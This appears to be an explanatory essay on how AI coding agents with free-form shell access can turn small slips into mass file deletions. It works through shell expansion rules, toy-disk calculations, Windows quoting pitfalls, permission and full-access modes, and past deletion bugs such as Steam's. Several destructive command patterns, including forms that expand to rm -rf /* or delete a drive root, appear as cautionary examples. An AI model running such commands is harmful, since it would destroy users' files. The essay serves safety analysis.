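# Why free-form shell access turns small agent errors into catastrophic ones

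## How an agent acts through a shell

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions on a computer and reading the results. The model only produces text, so a program called the harness passes the model's actions to the computer and returns the output. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take many of their actions through a shell, a program such as bash, PowerShell or cmd.exe that reads a line of text and runs the commands in it.

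An agent has free-form shell access when it is allowed to send the shell any text. The alternative is a set of structured tools, which are named actions with typed fields, such as `delete_folder(path)`. The model chooses the action and fills in the values. A shell line is a small program, and a slip in it, such as a missing value or a stray space, can change which files it affects. A command meant to delete one folder can delete a whole disk.

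### Files, folders and permissions

Suppose a programmer, Ana, keeps a project in a folder named `shop`. That folder contains another named `build`, which holds files that her tools generate from the source code. Deleting `build` is routine because the tools can regenerate everything in it.

On Linux and macOS, all files sit in a single tree of folders. The top of the tree is the root, written `/`, and each user has a home folder below it, such as `/home/ana`. A path is text that names a place in the tree. An absolute path, such as `/home/ana/shop/build`, starts from the root. A relative path starts from the working directory, the folder in which a program is currently running. If that is `/home/ana/shop`, then `build` names the same folder as the absolute path above. Two dots (`..`) stand for the folder one level up. Windows has a separate tree for each drive and uses backslashes. According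 to Microsoft's documentation, a Windows path that begins with a backslash starts at the root directory regardless of the current one, so `build` and `\build` name different places even though they differ by only one character.

Shells also let commands use shorthand. A tilde (`~`) stands for the home folder. A variable is a named value, so `$BUILD` stands for whatever text `BUILD` holds. A wildcard is a pattern that stands for every matching name, so `*.log` covers all the files in a folder whose names end in `.log`. A variable can also be empty, which the standard for Unix-type shells defines as a valid value (The Open Group, 2024). Oregon State University's *The Shell Command Language* explains that a variable nobody has set also becomes an empty string. By default, neither case produces an error.

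The operating system runs every program under a user's account and checks that account's permissions whenever the program tries to read, write or delete something. An agent that Ana starts on her own laptop normally runs under her account, so it gets "Permission denied" if it tries to read another user's private file, but it can change or delete her own source code, photographs and tax records. The reach of an action is everything it could change, given its permissions and the paths it can address. The reach of an ordinary agent command is roughly everything Ana could delete herself, while a command run under an administrator's account has almost no limits.

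### One deletion from start to finish

Ana asks her agent to delete the build folder. The model replies with a short structured message whose important part is a command string, the line of text for the shell:

```
{"command": "rm -rf ~/shop/build"}
```

Writing a command does not change any files. Anthropic's *Bash tool* documentation stresses that Claude, the company's model, does not run commands itself. The developer's application runs them in a bash process and sends back the output. The core of Anthropic's sample harness writes the model's string, unaltered, into the input of a running bash process, followed by a marker line that shows where the output ends. Anthropic advises developers to add checks before this step and to isolate the whole session, but the shell itself interprets the text.

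The shell first breaks the line into words and operators and groups them into commands. It then performs expansion, which means that it replaces variables, tildes and wildcards with other text. (The exact order of these steps, and the quoting marks that switch some of them off, decide what a small mistake does.) Here `~/shop/build` becomes `/home/ana/shop/build`. The first item that results is the name of the program to run, `rm`, and the remaining items are its arguments. The program receives them as an argument list, already separated:

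```
"rm", "-rf", "/home/ana/shop/build"
```

`rm` receives the path the shell expanded from the tilde, not the tilde itself. It cannot distinguish a path the model wrote out in full from one the shell built from a variable.

The letters after the hyphen are options. According to GNU's *rm* manual, `-r` removes the listed folders and their contents recursively, and `-f` suppresses all prompts to the user and ignores files that do not exist. `rm` works through the tree and calls the operating system to delete each item. The operating system checks Ana's permissions and changes the disk. When `rm` finishes, it returns an exit code, which is zero for success and any other number for failure.

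The model gets little feedback from its commands. A successful `rm` prints nothing, and the sample harness returns only printed output, so the model gets an empty text. It gets the same empty text if the path was misspelled and no such folder existed, because `-f` ignores missing files, or if `rm` deleted the wrong folder. Claude Code also considers exit codes. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, it treats an exit code of 1 as a failure except for a few commands, such as the search program `grep`, where 1 has a harmless meaning. But an exit code shows only whether the program carried out its arguments, not whether they were the right ones.

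The effect of a command also depends on the commands run before it. Anthropic's sample harness runs every command in the same bash process, so the working directory and all variables persist. Claude Code starts a new process for each command. It keeps a change of working directory only if the new directory is within the project or another approved folder, and it doesn't keep variables. If a model sets `BUILD` to a folder's path in one command and uses `$BUILD` in the next, it will get the path in the sample harness but an empty string in Claude Code, unless the variable already had a value from elsewhere.

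### Why there is no recycle bin

The Windows counterpart of `rm -rf` is `rmdir /s /q`. The `/s` option deletes a folder and everything inside it, and `/q` skips the confirmation. Neither command moves the deleted files to a recycle bin.

The bin is a feature of the file manager, and the operating system's own delete operation does not use it. In 2010, Zaretskii told fellow developers of the Emacs text editor that the Windows bin belongs to Explorer, and that a program must call a special Explorer interface to put files there. The `del` command in cmd.exe calls the ordinary Windows function, which deletes the file without moving it to the bin. Ekstrand had earlier given the same explanation for the Trash folder of Linux desktops on the Emacs developers' mailing list.

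Deleting a file does not always destroy its data at once. GNU's manual warns users who need to keep data secret that the contents of a removed file are usually recoverable. But recovery takes special software, and the chances of success fall as the system writes new data over the freed space, so a backup is a much more reliable way to get files back.

By default, `rm` stops with an error if told to recursively delete the root folder, but it has no equivalent protection for Ana's home folder. It asks for confirmation in some other situations, but this helps little with agents, even without `-f`. For example, `rm` automatically asks about write-protected files only when its input comes from a terminal, and in Anthropic's sample harness the input comes from another program.

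### The same deletion in three forms

An agent does not need a shell to delete a folder. The same request can take three forms, starting with the command string:

```
rm -rf ~/shop/build
```

A harness can also start `rm` directly and hand it an argument list. In the programming language Python this looks as follows:

```
subprocess.run(["rm", "-rf", "/home/ana/shop/build"])
```

Or the model can call a structured tool with a typed path field:

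```
{"name": "delete_folder", "input": {"path": "/home/ana/shop/build"}}
```

If all goes well the result is identical. What differs is which component interprets the text on the way.

| Step | Command string | Argument list, no shell | Structured tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the text into items | Shell | None needed | None needed |
| Replacing `~`, variables and wildcards | Shell | Does not happen | Does not happen |
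| Reading `-rf` as options | `rm` | `rm` | No options to read |
| Checking the path against rules | Only if the harness analyses the string | Harness, if its developer adds a check | Tool's own code, if its developer adds a check |
| Finding the folder that the path names | Operating system | Operating system | Operating system |

*subprocess*, Åstrand's manual for the part of Python that starts other programs, recommends passing arguments as a list in most cases. Without a shell, every character passes safely to the program, including those with a special meaning in shell language. Setting `shell=True` restores the expansion of wildcards, variables and the tilde, but the developer must then quote everything correctly. If the list contained `~/shop/build`, `rm` would look for a folder literally named `~`, find none and stop. The build folder would remain, which is a minor bug.

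With `delete_folder`, the model supplies one value and does not choose which program runs. The tool's code can reject that value if it is blank or lies outside the project, and otherwise calls the operating system's delete functions. Claude Code has many tools like this in addition to its shell. For example, its Edit tool replaces one exact piece of text in a file with another, and returns an error if the old text occurs more than once, unless the model has set a field to replace every occurrence.

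Typed fields alone achieve little. Anthropic's bash tool is a named tool with a field, `command`, that holds a string, but the receiving program treats that string as code. A `delete_folder` tool whose author pastes the path into a shell command has the same problem, so it does not count as a structured tool here. The distinction is even less clear on Windows. Åstrand notes that Python has to turn an argument list back into a single string there, because the underlying Windows function accepts only strings, and that the system may run batch files through a shell whatever the developer intended.

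None of the three forms protects against a path that is well formed but wrong. If the model supplies `/home/ana/shop/src`, the source code is deleted in all three cases. The operating system also resolves `..` in all of them, so `/home/ana/shop/build/../src` deletes the same directory unless the tool's code works out where the path leads before deleting anything.

### Why coding agents have shells

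Developers give agents shells mainly because one tool gives access to nearly every program on the machine. Anthropic's examples include running tests, building projects, installing packages, recording changes in the version-control system git, searching files, making backups and inspecting running processes. With structured tools, someone would have to write and describe an action for each of these. The bash tool's definition adds 325 tokens (word fragments) to a request to Claude Opus 5, no matter how many programs the agent can use through it. An April 2026 version of Anthropic's *Bash tool* page called shell access "a foundational agent capability". SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, has a ranking in which models get a bash shell and no other tool.

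Shells also combine programs. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in plain English, describes the Unix tradition of small, general programs that scripts join into larger ones. An agent can send the output of one program into another and get a tool that nobody built in advance. The paper also notes that shell commands are hard to test because they change things outside the program, such as the file system. When a language model writes the commands, the user is further removed from their exact logic and less likely to notice a mistake.

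### Permission prompts and full-access modes

The traditional safeguard is a permission prompt, which shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) appeared in March, Claude Code showed a prompt by default for every file write and bash command. The user approves the command string before the shell interprets it, so if a deletion command contains `$BUILD`, the prompt does not show which folder will be deleted.

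People also tire of approval prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some frustrated Codex users switch to full access, while others write standing permissions that are far too broad. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority had approved every command that begins with `python`, which amounts to approving almost anything.

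A full-access mode lets the agent's commands run without stopping for approval. OpenAI's *Sandbox* documentation for Codex describes two separate controls. The sandbox enforces limits on which files and networks a command can access, and the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. Full access in Codex turns off both. The nearest equivalent in Claude Code is `bypassPermissions`, which disables nearly all prompts and safety checks. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* tells users to reserve it for isolated environments, such as containers or virtual machines, where the agent cannot damage the host system. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in this mode, though the figure does not distinguish isolated machines from people's own laptops.

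Even there, Claude Code still prompts the user before running an `rm` or `rmdir` command aimed at the root, home or working directory. It also prompts for `rm -rf "$DIR"/*`, since an empty `DIR` would make that command delete from the root. Both companies have also added a mode between constant prompts and none, in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. Anthropic made its version the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

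### Two questions for the evidence

The case against shells needs evidence of amplification, meaning that a small change in a command greatly increases the damage, and evidence that a structured tool would have prevented it. An agent deleting the wrong folder through a shell is not enough, because it might have sent the same wrong path to `delete_folder`. Some mistakes also arise before the agent uses any tool. Gyawali and colleagues give the example of a request to delete all log files in a folder, which does not specify whether to include subfolders and hidden files. A typed field does not resolve that ambiguity.

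Whether to replace an agent's shell with structured tools depends partly on how much of its work it could still do. If structured tools cover nearly all the work, even a modest reduction in risk could justify the switch, but if agents fail at many more tasks without a shell, it may make more sense to let them keep it and limit what they can access through it.

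## What the shell's rules imply about small mistakes

A shell interprets every line by fixed rules, so anyone who knows the rules can work out what a slip will do without running it. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024), part of the POSIX standards, defines the rules for Unix-type shells. Greenberg and Blatt (2020), in *Executable Formal Semantics for the POSIX Shell*, turned the standard into a mathematical model that also runs as a shell. They compared it with seven existing shells, including bash, on three sets of tests, and it followed the standard more closely than any of them. The model also shows at which points an error can stop a command.

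### The order of processing

Suppose Ana has a second, smaller computer with a project named `app`. Before each new build, a script empties the project's build folder with two lines:

```
DIR=/home/ana/app/build
rm -rf "$DIR"/*
```

The shell begins by breaking the second line into words. A blank ends a word unless it stands inside quotation marks, so the line has three words: `rm`, `-rf` and `"$DIR"/*`. At this point the shell has not looked up any values. It then expands each word in four stages:

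1. Substitution. The shell replaces a leading tilde with the home folder and each variable with its value. It also performs command substitution, which means that it runs any command written inside `$(...)` and puts the command's output in its place.
2. Word splitting. If text from an unquoted variable or command substitution contains blanks, the shell cuts the word there.
3. Wildcards. The shell replaces each pattern with a sorted list of the names that match. If nothing matches, the pattern stays as it is.
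4. Quote removal. The shell drops the quotation marks that Ana typed.

In Ana's script, substitution turns the last word into `"/home/ana/app/build"/*`. Splitting doesn't change it because the value is quoted. The wildcard stage finds 200 files, and after quote removal `rm` receives `-rf` followed by 200 paths.

Bash adds an earlier stage that expands lists in braces, such as `{a,b}`. According to GNU's *Shell Expansions*, only brace expansion, word splitting and wildcards can turn one word into several, apart from a few special variables. Splitting can also remove a word entirely, so an empty variable disappears from the argument list unless it is quoted, in which case it leaves an empty argument.

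When the shell first divides the line, it therefore acts only on the blanks that Ana typed. It acts on blanks and asterisks in an unquoted variable's value later, after substitution. It does not look for command separators again at that point, so a semicolon inside a value cannot start a new command.

Ana can switch off some of this with quoting. Single quotes make everything between them literal. Double quotes make blanks, wildcards and tildes literal. Inside double quotes, the dollar sign and the backquote (an older way to write command substitution) keep their special meanings, as does the backslash in some positions.

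Greenberg and Blatt remark that the shell's expansion process can very easily give a command too many or too few arguments. In their model, an error can arise only during the first stage, for example from a malformed variable expression. The later stages of splitting, wildcard expansion and quote removal always produce some argument list, whatever text they start from. The shell also silently accepts many conditions that look like errors, such as a wildcard that matches nothing.

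### Six slips on a toy disk

To put numbers on the damage, suppose Ana's disk holds these files:

| Location | Files | Can Ana's account delete them? |
|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/app/build` | 200 | Yes |
| `/home/ana/app/src` | 300 | Yes |
| `/home/ana/photos` | 4,000 | Yes |
| `/home/ana/.config` (hidden settings) | 500 | Yes |
| `/backup` | 5,000 | Yes |
| System folders such as `/bin` and `/etc` | 100,000 | No |

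The project has 500 files and the home folder has 5,000. Ana's account can delete 10,000 of the 110,000 files on the disk. The script's working directory is `/home/ana`, and the script deletes 200 files when it runs correctly. Each line of the next table contains one mistake.

| Slip | Command | What `rm` receives after `-rf` | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty variable | `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` | `/backup`, `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | 10,000 |
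| Stray space in a path | `rm -rf /home/ana/ app/build/*` | `/home/ana/`, then 200 paths in `app/build` | 5,000 |
| Unquoted value with a space at its end | `rm -rf $DIR/*` | `/home/ana/app/build`, `/backup`, `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | 10,000 |
| Quoted tilde | `mkdir -p "~/app/build"` and later `rm -rf ~` | `/home/ana` | 5,000 |
| Variable expanded by the outer shell | `bash -c "DIR=/home/ana/app/build; rm -rf $DIR/*"` | `/backup`, `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and so on | 10,000 |
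| Failed change of directory | `cd /home/ana/app/biuld` and then `rm -rf *` | `app`, `photos` | 4,500 |

If `DIR` is empty, `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, and the pattern `/*` matches everything at the top of the disk. The protection that stops `rm` from deleting the root folder does not help, because none of the arguments is `/`. It would have blocked `rm -rf "$DIR/"`, which differs only by one asterisk and the position of a quotation mark. `rm -rf "$DIR"` would also have been harmless, because `-f` makes `rm` ignore a path that does not exist.

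The shell sorts the matching names, so `rm` starts with `/backup`. It prints an error for each system file that it lacks permission to delete, since The Open Group does not let `-f` suppress those messages, but prints nothing about the 10,000 files that it does delete. (A script for the games platform Steam contained a line of this kind.)

A variable can be empty because its name is misspelled or because a command failed. If the script sets `DIR=$(find_build)` and `find_build` crashes before printing anything, `DIR` is empty and the script continues by default. The Open Group points out a subtler case, `export X=$(false)`, where `false` is a program that prints nothing and always fails. The line still counts as a success because `export` succeeded in setting `X` to an empty string.

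The stray space after `/home/ana/` ends the word, so the shell passes `rm` two targets, which it handles separately. `rm` cannot remove the home folder itself, because Ana has no permission to change `/home`, but it deletes everything inside. The 200 build files are already gone when `rm` reaches them, and `-f` makes it ignore missing files. GNU's *Treating / specially* uses the same mistake, `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, to explain why `rm` normally won't delete the root folder.

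**Unquoted value.** Here `DIR` holds the right path followed by a space, perhaps copied from a settings file. Command substitution would not have removed the space, because it strips only trailing newlines from a command's output. Without quotation marks around `$DIR`, the shell splits the word at the space, so `/*` becomes a separate word, which the wildcard stage then expands. If `$DIR` had been quoted, the shell would have looked for a folder whose name ends in a space, found none and deleted nothing.

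A space inside a folder's name usually does less damage. If Ana keeps an old copy of the project in `/home/ana/app old` and runs the script on that copy's build folder, `rm` receives `/home/ana/app` and `old/build/*`. It deletes all 500 files of the current project and leaves the old copy untouched. The script may have worked for years before anyone gave it a folder with a space in its name. Gyawali and colleagues say the main extra difficulty of writing scripts, compared with typing single commands, is making sure they will behave correctly on inputs and machines that differ from today's.

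The shell expands a tilde to the user's home folder only if the tilde is unquoted and begins a word. If Ana runs `mkdir -p "~/backup"`, the command creates a folder named `~` in the working directory, with `backup` inside it. This does no harm until she notices the odd folder and tries to delete it with `rm -r ~`. The shell replaces the unquoted tilde with `/home/ana`, so the command targets her home folder instead. The shell can't detect the mistake because the command is valid.

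Omitting the quotation marks around a variable does not fix the first command either, because the shell doesn't expand the tilde when the variable holds the text `~/app/build`.

**Nested shells.** `bash -c` starts a second shell and hands it a piece of text to run. Double quotes leave the dollar sign active, so the outer shell replaces `$DIR` before the inner one starts. The outer shell has no variable of that name, and the inner shell therefore receives this:

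```
DIR=/home/ana/app/build; rm -rf /*
```

Single quotes around the text would have prevented the problem. The inner shell cannot detect it because the text it receives no longer refers to a variable. An option that makes unset variables an error would not help if Ana turned it on only in the inner shell.

The folder `biuld` does not exist, so `cd` prints an error and the working directory remains `/home/ana`. Under the standard, a script does not stop when an ordinary command fails. The next line therefore deletes the contents of the home folder, except for the 500 settings files, which survive because `*` does not match names that begin with a dot.

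Programmers often write `cd $DIR && rm -rf *`, where `&&` runs the second command only if the first succeeds. This catches a misspelled folder name but not an empty variable. If `$DIR` is empty, the shell runs `cd` without an argument, which goes to the home folder, according to The Open Group's *cd*. Because `cd` succeeded, `rm` then runs there. Adding quotation marks gives `cd ""`, and for years shells differed on what that did. In *Unspecified behaviour for cd "" causes a safety issue*, Clare complained to the maintainers of the standard that many scripts rely on `cd "$dir" || exit 1` for safety and that an empty variable defeats it. The maintainers accepted the complaint with changes.

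### Why lost text widens the target

In most of these examples, some text is lost between what Ana means and what `rm` receives. A value is missing, a space cuts a path short, or a change of directory does not happen. Because of how paths work, the deletion becomes larger, though in principle it could have become smaller or failed.

A path narrows down a location from left to right, and each further name selects a part of what came before. If one path is the beginning of another and the cut falls at a slash, the shorter path covers every file that the longer one covers, and usually more. On the toy disk the numbers grow quickly:

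| Path | Files below it |
|---|---|
| `/home/ana/app/build` | 200 |
| `/home/ana/app` | 500 |
| `/home/ana` | 5,000 |
| `/` | 110,000 |

If `/home/ana/app/build` is a real folder, then `/home/ana/app`, `/home/ana` and `/home` must be real folders too, so a path cut at a slash can never cause a "No such file" error. A bank, by contrast, rejects an account number with half its digits missing.

The shell could still prevent much of the damage if it treated missing text as an error, but by default it accepts both empty and unset variables. Scripts can use `set -u` to make unset variables an error, but variables set to an empty string still pass. After the first stage of expansion, nothing in the shell can reject the result.

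After that, the only remaining safeguards are `rm` itself and the operating system's permissions. `rm` refuses to delete the root folder or any path that ends in `.` or `..`. The Open Group added the rule about dots because of another slip, `rm -r .*`, which looks like a way to delete hidden files but can also match the parent folder. These rules don't protect a home folder, because `rm` cannot distinguish the ordinary folders Ana cares about from the rest.

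An empty variable is dangerous mainly at the end of a path, where it leaves the parent folder, or in front of `/*`, where it leaves the root. Suppose instead that the script contains `/home/ana/$PROJECT/build`. If `PROJECT` is empty, the path becomes `/home/ana//build`. The operating system treats the double slash as a single one, finds no folder named `build` directly under `/home/ana`, and nothing happens. The quoted tilde is a different kind of problem because no text is lost. The same character can be a folder's name or an abbreviation for Ana's entire home folder.

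A different shell design could avoid some of these problems. Oil Shell's *Simple Word Evaluation in Unix Shell* describes YSH, a newer shell in which a variable always produces exactly one argument, even if it is empty or contains spaces. That rule would have prevented the slip with the unquoted value, but it would not by itself have helped with an empty variable in front of `/*`, because joining an empty string to `/*` still gives `/*`.

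In *Word Expansion Supports POSIX Shell Interactivity*, Greenberg partly defends the traditional rules, conjecturing that expansion is an essential part of what makes the shell useful for interactive work. `~` and `*` save a person a lot of typing. The argument seems weaker for agents, which can easily write out a full path, though they still need wildcards or something like them to handle hundreds of files at once.

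### Most typos do nothing

People mistype commands every day and usually get nothing worse than an error message. The toy disk shows why. In its plain form, Ana's command is `rm -rf /home/ana/app/build/*`, and its path has 21 characters, any one of which she could leave out. In 19 cases the resulting path, such as `/home/an/app/build/*`, matches nothing on the disk, so `rm` deletes nothing. In the other two, which drop the last slash or the asterisk, `rm` deletes the build folder itself along with the 200 files, and the next build can recreate the folder.

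A stray space is more dangerous. There are 20 places inside the path where one could fall:

| Where the space falls | Places | Files deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a name, or right after the first slash | 12 | 0 |
| Just before or after the slash that follows `app` | 2 | 500 |
| Right after the last slash | 1 | 4,500 |
| Just before or after the slash that follows `home` or `ana` | 4 | 5,000 |
| Right before the last slash | 1 | 10,000 |

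The most common outcome is that nothing happens, but the average over all 20 places is 1,775 deleted files, almost nine times the 200 Ana wanted to delete. None of the 20 deletes exactly those 200. Most slips are harmless, but a minority do damage far out of proportion to the change in the text. The worst outcome comes from a space two characters before the end of the path. `rm` then receives `/home/ana/app/build` and, as a separate target, everything that matches `/*`.

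Because of `-f`, `rm` prints an error message in only one of the 12 harmless cases, the one where it receives `/` and refuses to delete it. In the other 11 it prints nothing, just as it does after a successful deletion, so Ana or her agent may build the project on top of old files without knowing that the cleanup failed.

The average of 1,775 depends on an invented disk and counts every position equally, so it is not a forecast. Real mistakes have causes that make some positions more likely than others. A person might hit the space bar while reaching for the slash, but a language model builds its commands from chunks of text rather than single keystrokes, so its slips may cluster in different places. It follows from the shell's rules that a small slip can destroy a whole home folder, and that losing the end of a path tends to enlarge a deletion. Finding out how often people or agents make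 such slips requires incident reports and measurements.

### Command lines on Windows

On Linux and macOS, the shell passes a new program a list of separate arguments. Windows passes the command line as a single string, which each program splits into arguments itself, so different programs can split the same string differently.

Many follow a convention from Microsoft's C compiler. Blanks separate arguments, and double quotes hold an argument with blanks together. A backslash is an ordinary character unless it comes directly before a double quote, in which case it can make that quotation mark part of the text. This is awkward on a system whose paths consist of backslashes. Suppose Ana runs an imaginary program, `tool`, on a folder:

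```
tool "C:\Users\Ana\my app\" /log
```

The backslash before the second quotation mark cancels its special meaning, so the argument does not end there. `tool` receives a single argument, `C:\Users\Ana\my app" /log`, instead of a folder and an option. Windows does not allow quotation marks in file names, so this longer path cannot exist and the likely result is an error.

cmd.exe, the older Windows shell, has different rules. A backslash never protects a quotation mark there. With the option `/c`, cmd treats the rest of its command line as a command to run, and it may first remove some of the quotation marks. It keeps them only under narrow conditions. There must be exactly two, for instance, and the text between them must be the name of a program file. Otherwise, if the text begins with a quotation mark, cmd removes that one and the last one on the line. PowerShell, the newer shell, has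 a third set of rules, in which the backtick takes the role that the backslash has in bash.

These rules meet when someone deletes a folder from PowerShell with `rmdir /s /q`. In PowerShell, `rmdir` is another name for its own deletion command, `Remove-Item`, which does not have those options. To get the older version, Ana has to start cmd and pass it the whole command as text. If the folder is `C:\Users\Ana\my app\build`, the path contains a space and needs quotation marks of its own inside the outer pair. The correct line uses backticks:

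```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q `"C:\Users\Ana\my app\build`""
```

PowerShell turns each backtick and quotation mark into a plain quotation mark and starts cmd with this command line:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q "C:\Users\Ana\my app\build""
```

There are now four quotation marks, so cmd removes the first and the last. What remains is the intended command, and `rmdir` receives one path:

```
rmdir /s /q "C:\Users\Ana\my app\build"
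```

Now suppose Ana writes backslashes instead of backticks. The mistake is easy to make because a backslash is the correct way to escape a double quote inside a double-quoted string in both bash and JSON, the text format models commonly use to send tool calls.

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"C:\Users\Ana\my app\build\""
```

To PowerShell, a backslash is an ordinary character, so the second quotation mark closes the string. The text after it becomes separate arguments, cut at the space in `my app`. Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows, puts the pieces together like this:

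```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \" C:\Users\Ana\my app\build\
```

There are exactly two quotation marks, but the text between them is not the name of a program file. cmd removes both and runs the rest:

```
rmdir /s /q \ C:\Users\Ana\my app\build\
```

`rmdir` now has three targets. `C:\Users\Ana\my` probably doesn't exist, and `app\build\` is a relative path that may or may not exist. The third target is a single backslash, which means the root of the current drive. With `/s` and `/q`, `rmdir` deletes everything there that Ana's account is allowed to delete, without a confirmation prompt. PowerShell 7 builds the command line somewhat differently, so the outcome can depend on the version.

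At no point did a program come across text that was invalid under its own rules. PowerShell saw a complete string followed by more arguments, cmd saw a pair of quotation marks to remove, and `rmdir` saw a valid path. Ana could have avoided the whole chain by using PowerShell's own command, with the path in single quotes:

```
Remove-Item -Recurse -Force -LiteralPath 'C:\Users\Ana\my app\build'
```

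Only PowerShell interprets this line. The single quotes make the path one argument, so the space in `my app` needs no escaping, and `-LiteralPath` turns off wildcard matching.

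## Deletion disasters in software written by people

Several of the slips on Ana's toy disk have occurred in real software, including products from Apple, Valve and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In six cases between 2001 and 2024, a script deleted far more than its authors intended or came close to doing so on customers' machines. People wrote all six scripts, using the same shell commands that agents write today, so the cases show what the shell contributes to a disaster without a language model involved.

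### Spaces that cut a path in two

In November 2001, Apple released version 2.0 of iTunes, its music player, for Mac OS X. The installer's script deleted any older copy of the program. Benson (2001), in *Has a Debian developer ever unintentionally wiped out user files like Apple?*, quoted the faulty lines in a discussion on a mailing list of Debian, a version of Linux. This one did the deleting:

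```
rm -rf $2Applications/iTunes.app 2> /dev/null
```

Here `$2` is the second value the installer passed to the script, evidently the location of the disk where the user wanted to install iTunes. Benson explained that the deletion had to be recursive because an application on Mac OS X is really a folder, which the desktop displays as a single file. The end of the line discards any error messages.

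The path has no quotation marks. Suppose a Mac has two extra disks, `Music` and `Music Old`, which Mac OS X attaches as `/Volumes/Music` and `/Volumes/Music Old`. If the owner installs iTunes on the second, the shell splits the path at the space and passes `rm` two targets, `/Volumes/Music` and `Old/Applications/iTunes.app`. The first is an entire disk that has nothing to do with the installation. A disk name beginning with a space would be worse, because the first target would be `/Volumes/`, the folder that holds all the extra disks.

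The script checked for an old copy of iTunes before deleting anything, but the check used the same unquoted path. Today's bash would report an error at the extra word and skip the deletion. The shell that ran Apple's script presumably ignored that word and checked only whether `/Volumes/Music` existed.

A Mac's startup disk is named "Macintosh HD" by default, which also contains a space, but its path is `/`. A tester who installed iTunes on a Mac with one disk would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

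MacTech's *Apple recommends third party software to fix iTunes 2 Mac OS X* (2001) reported that Apple acknowledged the data loss and posted an updated installer. Apple told affected users not to write anything to an erased disk and to try Norton Utilities or TechTool Pro, two commercial repair programs. Quotation marks around the path would have prevented the loss. *Risks of the space character in Unix filenames* (Spinellis, 2001) traced the problem to the shell's default handling of file names.

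In the second case, the space was a typing mistake. Bumblebee was a free program that let Linux laptops switch between two graphics chips. In May 2011 its installer contained this line:

```
rm -rf /usr /lib/nvidia-current/xorg/xorg
```

The programmer meant to delete a single path inside `/usr/lib`, but a space after `/usr` made the first target the folder that holds most of the programs on a Linux system. Permissions did not prevent the deletion because the installer had to run with administrator rights. Lévesque (2011), in *nvidia/nvidia systems*, told other users that the installation had failed halfway and left "no /usr directory". Lévesque had tried it on a test partition. The developers fixed the bug by deleting one character.

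### How Steam deleted a backup drive

On Linux, a script named `steam.sh` starts Steam, Valve's program for buying and running games. In January 2015, a user called keyvin reported that Steam had deleted every file belonging to his account, including those on the 3 TB external drive he used for backups.

The script first has to find out which folder it is in. A shell script receives its own name as `$0`, the zeroth argument, in whatever form the caller used. Steam's script worked out its folder like this:

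```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
```

The expression `${0%/*}` removes the last slash in the script's name and everything after it, which normally leaves the folder. The script then changes to that folder, prints its path with `echo`, and stores the output in `STEAMROOT`. If the change fails, `echo` never runs and `STEAMROOT` is set to an empty string. This happens, for example, if someone opens a terminal in Steam's folder and types `bash steam.sh`. The script's name then contains no slash, so nothing is removed, and the script tries to change into `steam.sh`, which is a file. Virtual Curiosities' *It Happened* also attributes the bug to the handling of the zeroth argument.

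The script continued with an empty `STEAMROOT`. Further down, it contained a comment and a deletion:

```
# Scary!
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

If the variable is empty, the second line becomes `rm -rf /*`. The quotation marks are correctly placed, but they don't prevent this. As GamingOnLinux's *Steam has a rather silly bug and it can remove your files* (2015) pointed out, the script did not check the folder at all, although the comment suggests that someone at Valve knew the line was dangerous.

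Neither keyvin nor most of the other victims had asked Steam to delete anything. According to Hackaday's *How A Steam Bug Once Deleted All Of Someone’s User Data* (2024), the line was in a function, `reset_steam()`, that ran only when Steam tried to repair a failed start by removing and reinstalling itself. Another unset variable triggered that function. A second user, doofy, hit the bug by running the script directly with debugging on, and was the first to point out the line. CIO's *Scary Steam for Linux bug erases all the personal files on your* adds that some victims had used the script's `--reset` option and others had moved Steam's folders.

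keyvin had moved the folder to another drive. Steam then failed to start, crashed and reinstalled itself. Nobody has fully reconstructed what happened on his computer, but the two faults may well have had a common cause. A script that cannot find its own folder is likely to fail at starting Steam, and it is also likely to have an empty `STEAMROOT`. In that case the repair function was most likely to run exactly when it was most dangerous.

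The deletion reached keyvin's external drive because Linux attaches extra drives as folders in its single directory tree, and his was under `/media`. The pattern `/*` matches everything at the top of that tree, including `/media`, and `rm -r` continues into any drive it finds there. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* explains that permissions protected the operating system's files, but not the user's own files on any attached drive. A backup drive that is always connected guards against a broken disk but not against this kind of deletion. Fortunately, most of keyvin's important files were also in the cloud.

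While Valve investigated, PC Gamer's *Valve investigating scary sounding Steam bug on Linux* advised readers not to move their Steam folder. Valve later released a corrected script.

### Variables from another version of the script

Two further disasters involved an empty variable that did have a value somewhere else. Squid is a program that organisations use to relay and store web traffic. In *service squid restart sometimes leaves duplicate processes*, Lozano (2014) reported to Red Hat, a company that sells a version of Linux, that restarting Squid sometimes started a new copy before the old one had shut down. Lozano proposed a new restart function, which checked that Squid had stopped and then ran this line before starting it again:

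```
rm -rf $SQUID_PIDFILE_DIR/*
```

Lozano later explained that the deletion was already in the version of the script Lozano used, which came from an unofficial Squid package, and was not part of the proposed change. Red Hat's developer Šimerda found no trace of it in the company's records, which went back to 2004. Red Hat's script apparently never set the variable in the deletion command, so when Red Hat adopted the function, the command became `rm -rf /*`. Restarting Squid runs the script with administrator rights.

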